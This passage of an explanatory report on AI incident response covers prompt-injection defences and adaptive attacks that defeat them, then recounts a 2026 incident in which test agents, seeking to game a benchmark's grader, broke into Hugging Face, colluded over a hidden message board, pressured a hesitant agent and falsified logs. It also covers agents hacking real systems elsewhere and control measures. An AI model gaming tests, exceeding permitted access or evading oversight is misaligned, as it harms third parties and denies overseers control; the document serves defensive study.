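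Two standard limits on changes to images show how easily an attack can fall outside the set. The L2 norm, which the smoothing certificate uses, measures the combined size of all the changes, while the L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single brightness value. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses limits of 2.0 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞. If an attacker changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by four brightness levels out of 255, the change is within the L∞ limit, but its L2 norm is about 6.1, three times the limit. If the attacker changes one value from darkest to brightest, the L2 norm is 1, within the limit, but the L∞ norm is almost 64 times the limit. So a guarantee up to one limit doesn't imply a guarantee up to the other, and an attack may exceed both.

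In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) designed four new ways of distorting pictures and tried them on existing defences, most of which developers had measured only against small L2 or L∞ changes. The defences gave little protection against the new distortions. Later tests are broader. For example, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers models that researchers trained against L∞ changes and then tested on 23 types of change.

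Threat models for language models often make assumptions about what the attacker knows. MELON's developers called it a "provable defense" in their paper's title, but it depends on the attacker not anticipating the hidden request. In one test, Nasr and colleagues' search beat it 76 per cent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time once the attacker had the paper and the code. CaMeL's guarantee also has limits. Narisetty and colleagues note that its developers showed that information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signals that the rules don't control.

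### What layers and quick repairs achieve

Defenders can reply that a countermeasure can be useful without being unbreakable. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the PIGuard filter raised the median number of queries before the first successful attack from 13 to 46. Stacking several filters didn't stop the attacks, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worthwhile for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

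Those extra queries help the defender only if somebody notices them. If the bank's assistant alerts staff after ten suspicious emails from one sender, an attacker who needs 46 attempts is likely to be caught. But nobody will notice if the attacker rehearses on a private copy of the product, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance's antivirus software. Rehearsing on a different model is less reliable. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition.

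Adding layers of defence can also make an agent less useful. With PIGuard in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74 to 39 per cent. Few companies would accept that drop, and loosening the filter to restore the agent's usefulness would let more attacks through.

A second layer is more valuable if it doesn't share the model's weaknesses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups whose models held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Developers can write such a check when they know exactly what must not get out, such as a password, but it is much harder to write one for something as broad as "confidential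 business information".

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that controls an agent's actions from outside the model by checking each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8 per cent to 4.2 per cent. An attack that the researchers wrote to get round Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one type of adaptive attack on one small model, and they say the result doesn't establish that such rules will hold in general. Twelve other defences also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues tested them.

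If new variants will keep getting through, the defender can at least close each one quickly, with a procedure like Rapid Response. The benefit depends on how often variants appear and how long each stays open. Suppose they arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per week, and each works for a time *T* before the defender blocks it. At any given moment, the system is exposed if at least one variant arrived within the preceding period *T*. The average number of arrivals in that period is λ*T*, and for random arrivals the probability of none is *e*^(−λ*T*). The share of time during which the system is exposed is therefore

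1 − *e*^(−λ*T*).

For example, if two new variants appear each week and each takes three days to repair, λ*T* = 2 × 3/7 ≈ 0.86, and the system is exposed about 58 per cent of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day reduces exposure to about 25 per cent. The table also gives figures for twice as many variants.

| Time each variant stays open | Two variants a week | Four variants a week |
|---|---|---|
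| Three days | 58% | 82% |
| One day | 25% | 44% |
| Six hours | 7% | 13% |

If attackers double their output, the defender has to halve the repair time to keep exposure at 25 per cent. Automated attackers may well increase the number of variants, so a team that repairs at a constant speed could gradually become more exposed. Slow repairs are a problem even when new flaws are rare. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, and at that speed a single new flaw a year would leave a system exposed about 34 per cent of the time.

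Real attackers choose when to release variants. Someone with five unused variants can send one, hold back the other four, and send the next as soon as the defender blocks the first. This keeps the system exposed far longer than predicted by the formula, which assumes random release. A repair that covers the whole family of variants, as Rapid Response attempts, can also stop the unused ones from working.

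The time *T* starts when a variant first works, even if staff notice it later. Suppose the three days in the illustrative case consist of two days to notice the attack and one to block it. Halving the time to block it would reduce exposure from 58 to 51 per cent, while halving the time to notice it would reduce exposure to 44 per cent. A team in that position should improve its monitoring before speeding up retraining.

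## Which incidents fall outside every list of known attacks?

Many harmful events match nothing in a catalogue of attacks, usually because nobody attacked. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a count by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. Of 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, 95 per cent had no attacker. In-Q-Tel's examples include user error, discrimination and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from. By contrast, a reworded prompt injection may get past a filter, but responders who spot it will know which playbook to use.

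The count of about 161 accidents and eight attacks probably understates attacks, because victims often don't disclose them. But even if the media had reported every accident and only one attack in ten, there would have been 80 attacks, and two-thirds of incidents would still have had no attacker. A bigger limitation is that the count stops in 2021, before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use.

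In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) suggests why accidents are harder to catalogue than security flaws. McGregor runs the organisation behind the public AI Incident Database. Companies collaborate on security flaws because this makes their products more secure. They also need accident records to improve their products, but these records raise questions of product liability, which makes sharing them politically difficult.

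### Regular, irregular and unexampled threats

The sociologist Ron Westrum, in *A Typology of Resilience Situations* (2006), sorted threats by how well experience prepares people for them. A regular threat occurs often enough for an organisation to have a standard response. People can imagine an irregular threat, but there are too many such threats to write a procedure for each. An unexampled threat is so far outside the responders' experience that they must change their idea of what can happen before they can respond sensibly.

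| Threat | Example with an AI system | What a playbook can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | An email reuses a known prompt injection | The whole response |
| Irregular | A cloud service fails while a team is restoring a poisoned model | Parts, such as backups and phone numbers, for staff to combine |
| Unexampled | Hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents attack another company together | General measures only |

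The same event can belong in different rows for different people. An AI researcher may have spent years discussing a failure that an on-call engineer has never heard of. Threats also move up the table as people gain experience. Few security teams had heard of prompt injection in 2022, but it now has a sample playbook.

### Normal accidents and fantasy documents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have accidents that nobody could have listed. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways that designers didn't intend and operators can't easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to stop a failure from spreading. Small faults that are harmless alone can then combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because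 he thought they followed from the system's design, however careful its operators were.

A system with 30 parts can have 30 single failures, but 435 pairs of failures and 4,060 groups of three. A team could write 30 playbooks but not 4,060, and it wouldn't know in advance which combinations were dangerous. Adding a safety device as a 31st part creates 435 more groups of three.

Perrow's best-known example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, an indicator suggested that it had closed, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling. Andrew Hopkins disputed this example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). A very similar fault had occurred at another plant 18 months earlier, and the warnings that followed never reached the operators. If Hopkins is right, the organisations involved could have prevented the accident by passing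 on what some of their engineers already knew.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke was more sceptical about the plans themselves. He examined plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage, such as an enormous oil spill or a nuclear war. Planners often treated the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of something they could handle. Clarke called the results "fantasy documents" because they reassured regulators and the public more than they guided action. A company could produce one for AI by reusing its playbook for a hacked server and changing only the word "server" to "agent".

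Defenders of planning reply that preparing a plan builds skills and working relationships that remain useful even when the plan is wrong. New York City lost its emergency operations centre in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within days, officials had built a new one on a pier where they had been about to hold an exercise on biological terrorism. *Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2003) describes how staff drew on their earlier preparation and their contacts with other agencies. But everyone in New York could see that something extraordinary had happened, and such skills are less useful if responders mistake an unfamiliar incident for a familiar one.

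### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had disabled some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

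OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, study the agents' behavior for METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored answers, so they could trick it into passing them.

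On 11 July, the agents obtained confidential information from one of Hugging Face's production servers. They then ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. According to OpenAI, they went from access to a single server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They used two outside accounts as staging posts, one of which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

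Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that pointed to an intrusion. The company cut off access on 13 July, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

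OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
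| OpenAI staff see an agent using a message board, late May | Agents first obtain Hugging Face's data, 11 July | About six weeks |
| A security alert at OpenAI, 27 June | Agents first obtain Hugging Face's data, 11 July | Two weeks |
| Agents first obtain Hugging Face's data, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | About two days |
| Agents first obtain Hugging Face's data, 11 July | The alert at OpenAI that leads to the discovery, 19 July | Eight days |
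| The alert on 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| The alert on 19 July | OpenAI shuts down a last version of the research model, 29 July | Ten days |

The delay on 19 July mattered because the agents were still active. About two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

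To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to search a log of more than 17,000 actions. The technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) covers about four and a half days, or roughly 160 actions an hour. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards unexpectedly blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

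The two investigations leave some gaps. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 long transcripts using AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so the account of its missed alerts comes mainly from the company itself. OpenAI had little reason to invent details that made it look worse, but outsiders can't check whether the list of warnings is complete.

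### Similar cases at other companies

The July incident was unusually large, but other AI companies have since disclosed similar ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked real systems in pre-release testing. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents, according to a count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* by the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga. About half involved an outside party.

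| Company | What its agents did | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days before detection |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | About four months before Google confirmed it; no detection date given |
| Meta | Hacked real systems during testing | None given |

Only Anthropic's figure measures how long detection took. Google may have suspected a breach long before it confirmed one. The Mitiga executive reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system, but this doesn't show when OpenAI found out.

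For the victims, the date of notification can matter more than the date of detection. The executive points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim notified 84 days after an attack begins has six days to save the logs from its first day. A victim notified after four months would be about a month too late to save them.

The causes also differ. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its incidents. According to the Mitiga executive, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. In Westrum's terms, a wrongly connected test machine is an irregular threat at most. An ordinary check of the connection before the test could have prevented the harm, whatever the model did.

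### Was the July incident unforeseeable?

Much of what happened at OpenAI fits Perrow's theory. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents combined. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

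(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

A faulty exam question, normally a minor nuisance, gave hundreds of capable agents a reason to look for another way to pass. The agents moved quickly through Hugging Face's systems, as Perrow would expect in a tightly coupled system.

Hopkins's objection applies here too, because people at OpenAI had already seen most parts of the incident. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal service with administrator rights.

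They then did much of what a good playbook for a hacked server would require: they took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. The responders had repaired the server, but the agents' behaviour had caused the incident, so eradication was incomplete. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the message board was, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not yet understand what the board implied for containment.

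Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had anticipated this general kind of failure. OpenAI cites its work from a decade earlier on agents that find unintended ways to earn a reward, including a boat in a video game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. *AI Control*, published in 2023 by Greenblatt (later one of the METR investigators) and colleagues, examined how to use a model safely even if it tries to get round its safeguards. In January 2026, Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warned that existing response frameworks did not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". When NIST announced its May 2026 workshop, it described a new class of incidents in which AI systems were "both targets and sources of risk".

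Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the individual moves were familiar and only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Even so, one of the METR investigators titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. People can expect a kind of event and still be surprised by its timing or scale.

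On this evidence, this kind of incident was foreseeable, though its details probably were not. The forecasts were too general for an on-call engineer to use in judging when agents that exchange notes become an emergency. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan but is only now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, with triggers for escalation and clear authority to stop activity. Under one of the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

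OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is plausible, but it is the company's own, and OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident. As with filters tested on recorded attacks, the ability to catch July's agents is little evidence that the monitoring would catch agents that behave differently.

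OpenAI's account describes its original plan too briefly to show whether Clarke would have called it a fantasy document. Hugging Face's response supports the argument that planning builds capacity, because the company detected the intrusion, removed the attacker and replaced stolen credentials without knowing that the attacker was a test that had gone wrong. The break-in still spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

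### How a new kind of incident gets onto the list

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary recommendations, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order requires federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited supervision, but it can also apply to companies that use them.

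The agencies began by naming the new kind of incident a *control incident*. According to the National Law Review, one occurs when one or more AI agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An AI system is the source of a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

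The table applies the definition to several cases.

| Event | Who directed the agent? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Neither OpenAI nor an attacker | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Nobody | Yes |
| An assistant leaks files after reading a malicious email | The sender of the email | No, it is a prompt injection |
| A coding model inserts a flaw when it sees a trigger | Whoever planted the backdoor | No, it is data poisoning |

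Some cases are harder to classify. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that it shouldn't attack an outside company and paused, until another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The second agent might count as an adversary if we look only at that exchange. But no operator or attacker had directed the group, and the definition covers "one or more" agents, so it makes sense to treat the whole attack as uninstructed. Anthropic's models are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that they were told they were in a simulation. If a tester orders an attack on an imaginary company and the model attacks a real one, it isn't obvious that the model departed from its instructions.

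Responders will often have to contain an agent before they know whether a hidden injection directed it.

The Key Practices also define a *near-miss*, an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition may be the more useful of the two. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May would probably have qualified at least as a near-miss. If there had been a category for it and a duty to report it internally, the people in charge on 5 July might have known about the message board.

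Several of the practices would be unnecessary if the intruder were an ordinary hacker. Investigators should preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions, look for similar behaviour in related agents, and have people verify the important facts. They should also cross-check their findings with models from a different family, because a related model may share the suspect model's faults. Agents should have no access to the logs that record what they do. One reason is that, in the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors see.

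If the incident happened during training, the developer should also avoid a fix that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned tasks. A developer who penalised every case that a monitor caught might teach the next model to avoid the monitor.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. To be useful, an entry on a list of incidents must also explain the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address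 this. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a first playbook may have to rely on a provisional explanation.

### What the Key Practices offer victims

The Mitiga executive's main criticism is that the document was written for the companies whose agents cause incidents. None of the victims on the executive's list, which includes Hugging Face, the US State Department and the Australian agency that runs Medicare, was training or testing an agent when it was affected. The executive also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems.

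Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to buy more security, but the document's description of its audience supports the criticism. The Key Practices ask developers to notify everyone whose systems were compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They offer much less help to a company that has to respond before any developer contacts it, as Hugging Face had to.

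Such a company can still use its ordinary plan for an intrusion, because stolen credentials need replacing whether a person or an agent took them. The executive suggests that victims also search for anything an agent left behind, such as new applications, published software packages or notes for other agents. They should keep their own logs where agents can't alter them, check an agent's account of its actions, and make sure that developers know whom to contact. These steps take little effort, and most would help against human intruders as well.

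The executive's objection to the definition is weaker. A developer can reasonably exclude prompt injection and backdoors from control incidents, because those attacks have different causes and need different repairs, but the distinction hardly matters to a victim in the first few hours.

### Where the usual phases break down

In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, on the workshop's discussions in May. MeriTalk quotes its warning that the usual life cycles of incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. ExecutiveGov lists the problems that participants identified in detection, containment and investigation. The July incident supports some of the participants' concerns more than others.

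| Phase | Problem raised in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ordinary monitoring may miss what goes on in an agent's reasoning | Ordinary monitoring had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and did so again on 19 July |
| Containment | Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many services | Agents rebuilt their message board three days after OpenAI took the affected service offline |
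| Investigation | A model may act differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident | Investigators relied on saved messages and about 1,300 transcripts |

Participants recommended recording agents' reasoning, and such records might have explained the first alert. But OpenAI's existing tools had detected suspicious activity two weeks before the break-in, and the responders had traced it to the right test. Staff let the test continue, and better monitoring alone wouldn't have helped if they had still made that decision.

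The concern about containment proved better founded. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this. Participants called for containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, including withdrawing its credentials, rather than on the machine it runs on.

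Participants also warned that agent failures could develop faster than people can react. That was true inside Hugging Face, where the agents spread within hours. At OpenAI, however, the first warnings came weeks before the break-in, so responders had enough time but lacked a shared understanding of what they were seeing.

More than 400 people took part in the workshop, but the report collects their professional opinions without testing them. NIST plans to use the report to update Special Publication 800-61, possibly adding a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The Key Practices appeared 97 days after agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. NIST has set no deadlines for the rest of this work, so for now organisations that run agents outside training and testing will have to adapt the Key Practices themselves.

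## What can be prepared without knowing the attack?

Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its systems before it knew what they were. It could do this because cutting off access and replacing stolen credentials work against any intruder. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a debrief of another incident, in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands. The defenders relied mainly on the standard playbook, but carried it out faster and on a larger scale than most teams have practised.

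Organisations can prepare general measures like these for incidents that nobody has listed. The measures also give staff more time in a familiar attack they haven't recognised yet. But almost all of them interrupt useful work, and some fail when an organisation first tries them in an emergency.

### A plan for the weeks before anyone knows the cause

Finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, according to Brennen of In-Q-Tel. She recommends that every AI system have a *short-term containment plan*, written before deployment, that describes what to do with the system during the investigation.

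Planning for weeks without an AI system is different from planning for one night without it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort X-rays by urgency, which lets five radiologists do the work of six. If the hospital switches the system off for three weeks, it needs one extra shift a day, or 21 in total. Colleagues might cover the first two or three as a favour, but the hospital has to arrange the rest, and it can do that before it knows what could go wrong.

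The plan should therefore specify which functions may continue, who takes over the others and how long they can do so. It should also specify what evidence would justify returning the system to service if investigators never find a cause.

Brennen also wants organisations to have guidance on when to watch an incident and when to interrupt it. Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate at the same time. Stopping the harm first is the safer default when the cause is unknown, because nobody can predict what the system will do while they watch it.

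### Seeing and isolating the faulty part

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026; AI-IRS stands for "AI Incident Response System"), from Japan's AI safety institute, proposes a way to avoid switching off more than necessary. It assesses a system by two properties. *Observability* is how well people can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data flows while it runs. *Controllability* is how well they can limit the effects of its behaviour.

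| | Staff can control the parts | Staff can't control the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can see what is happening | They isolate the faulty part and keep the rest running | They watch the harm continue |
| Staff can't see what is happening | They stop far more than they need to | They can do neither, which is the most dangerous case |

A company with an assistant that searches documents could start in the top left box by recording which documents the assistant used for each answer and building a switch that turns off only the search. Japan AISI recommends a fallback mode in which such a system keeps answering without retrieved documents. It also recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges than the AI system, so that a fault in the system can't disable the controls.

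Japan AISI aims to isolate the smallest possible unit. This works well when staff have correctly identified the faulty unit, but it can fail when they are mistaken. In July, OpenAI's responders took one compromised service offline, and the agents rebuilt their message board within days. If harm is spreading or hard to reverse, it is better to contain a large part of the system first and release each piece once there is evidence that it is unaffected. Starting small is better when a mistake would have minor consequences and staff can quickly see whether the harm has stopped.

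The institute also wants an AI model, which it calls "AI as an Incident Judge", to work out the cause and choose the smallest sufficient measure from a list that people registered in advance. Restricting the model to that list is sensible, since a mistaken diagnosis can then lead only to an action somebody has already considered. But the model reads records that may contain the attacker's text, so the attack could mislead it too. A person should confirm the choice of any expensive or irreversible measure.

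AI-IRS is a conceptual framework, and Japan AISI illustrates its benefits with hypothetical incidents rather than measurements. The two properties are still useful for checking a system before deployment. For each component, engineers can ask whether they could tell that it had failed and whether they could stop it without stopping the rest of the system.

### Degrees of restriction

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of restrictions between leaving a model alone and switching it off. The paper is written for developers that offer very capable models through an online service, but a company with its own chatbot can use many of the same restrictions. The restrictions differ in how much responders need to know before using them.

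| Restriction | Example | What responders need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain accounts | Who is causing the harm |
| Users | Admit only approved accounts | Whom they can trust |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | That more use means more harm |
| Capabilities or features | Filter answers or limit how far the model acts by itself | Which capability is involved |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes uses or remove tools | Which uses could do most damage |
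| Shutdown | Withdraw the model or cut its power | That the harm justifies the outage |

Admitting only approved accounts is especially useful in an unexplained incident because it works without a diagnosis. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it for threats that are widespread or come from unknown people. A cap on prompts also works without a diagnosis, but its value depends on the type of harm. Cutting traffic by 90 per cent might prevent 90 per cent of false refunds, but it does little if a single answer could cause a disaster.

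One of their hypothetical cases shows how the steps work together. Shortly after 1 a.m., a newly released model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. About 15 per cent of answers are affected at first, rising to about 30 per cent over the next hour. When customers mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule blocks access for everyone except a short list of essential users.

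How soon this rule takes effect depends on a detail that O'Brien and colleagues leave open. In their case, people see only about a tenth of the faulty answers, while software uses the rest. If the rule counts complaints as a share of all answers, then even if everyone who sees a faulty answer complains, the figure in the first hour is only

0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

If the rule counts complaints as a share of all answers, the rate reaches 3 per cent only when 30 per cent of answers are faulty. If it counts only the answers that people see, and the fault affects those equally, the rate could reach 15 per cent at once. A team that copied the 3 per cent figure without deciding which answers to count might lose an hour or more.

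The essential users keep getting unrelated answers, so the restriction hasn't contained the fault. By 5 a.m., the security team suspects a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and orders a full shutdown because of the level of risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause. The team discovers only later that one running copy of the model had hijacked requests to other copies to gain computing power. The leader could act before knowing this because the company had delegated the authority in advance.

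These restrictions do not affect copies of the model outside the developer's control, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with public weights.

### What each general measure costs

General measures differ in what they stop, and an untested one may stop nothing.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What to test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Harm from certain users, features or heavy use | Legitimate users lose the same things | Whether it applies in every product that uses the model |
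| Credential revocation | Further actions through those accounts | Tasks break off halfway | How long the old credentials keep working |
| Fallback | Harm from the part it replaces | Slower or poorer service | Whether it can carry a full day's work |
| Rollback | Faults that arrived after the saved version | Later improvements and data | Whether the old version runs with today's software |
| Shutdown | Further harm from the system itself | The whole service | What else fails when it stops |
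| Logs the system can't alter | Loss of evidence | Storage and some privacy | Whether the AI agent's own account can change an entry |
| Named decision-makers | Delay | On-call pay and some needless stops | Whether they answer at night and have the access they need |
| Supplier contacts | Delay over faults outside the organisation | Time spent negotiating contracts | Whether the emergency number works and what records the supplier will hand over |

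Disabling an agent's account may not stop the agent immediately, because some services issue temporary access tokens that stay valid until they expire. If a token lasts an hour, the agent may keep acting for most of that hour. A test should measure the time from the order to revoke access to the last action the system accepts, rather than only check that the account is marked "disabled".

Rollback helps only if the saved version predates the fault, as in the earlier example of the poisoned document store. It may not help if older versions share the weakness. In O'Brien and colleagues' night-time case, the developer refuses to restore earlier models until it has checked whether they could behave the same way. A company with only one older version ready should plan for being unable to use it.

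Logs have to include enough detail for investigators to reproduce an incident. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity calls such a record a "reproducibility envelope" in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a collection of abstracts from the May workshop. To protect users' privacy, an organisation can encrypt full conversations, delete them after a fixed period and require two people to approve access.

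The people responsible need clear but different powers. In *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw, who manages incident response at Google, recommends a single owner for each incident, who coordinates the teams, keeps executives informed, sets priorities and connects related problems. O'Brien and colleagues describe the opposite approach for stopping work, used at Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. An organisation can combine the two by letting many people stop the AI system but only the incident's owner restart it. This will cause some needless stops, but it removes the risk that a necessary stop is delayed because one person can't be reached.

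Staff also need to know when a worrying event becomes an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. Until clear thresholds exist, a company can set its own that don't depend on the cause. For example, it could treat any payment above a certain amount as an emergency if no person approved it.

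### Why shutdown gets harder as others depend on the system

Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that both were so new that few other products relied on them. A company whose model has been in service for two years may have hundreds of customers who have built it into their own products, and some of those customers may run emergency services or power networks.

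An outage costs more with each new customer, so managers will want more evidence before shutting the model down. In the earlier stopping calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of an outage raises the threshold for stopping from a 4 per cent chance of an attack to 40 per cent, even though the attack is just as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues add that customers may switch to less cautious competitors, and that contracts promising a minimum level of service may put pressure on a developer to restore a dangerous model.

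Fallbacks can bring the threshold down again, provided that they work. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require them in contracts, at least for safety-critical uses, and to exempt emergency restrictions from service guarantees. Suppose 20 such customers each have a fallback that works 95 per cent of the time. If the fallbacks fail independently, the chance that all 20 work during a shutdown is

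0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one customer loses a vital service. The real risk may be higher if several fallbacks rely on the same second supplier, which could be overwhelmed when everyone switches at once. A developer can check for this shared dependence by asking customers what they would switch to, then arranging a short planned outage during a quiet period.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services writes in the NIST abstracts that responders may have to choose between killing an agent mid-task, rolling back a model and isolating a document store that other systems depend on. If an agent is stopped after charging a customer but before placing the order, someone has to correct the transaction. Engineers should therefore give agents a safe stopping point after each step and give staff a list of unfinished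 tasks to complete by hand.

### Working through an incident of unknown cause

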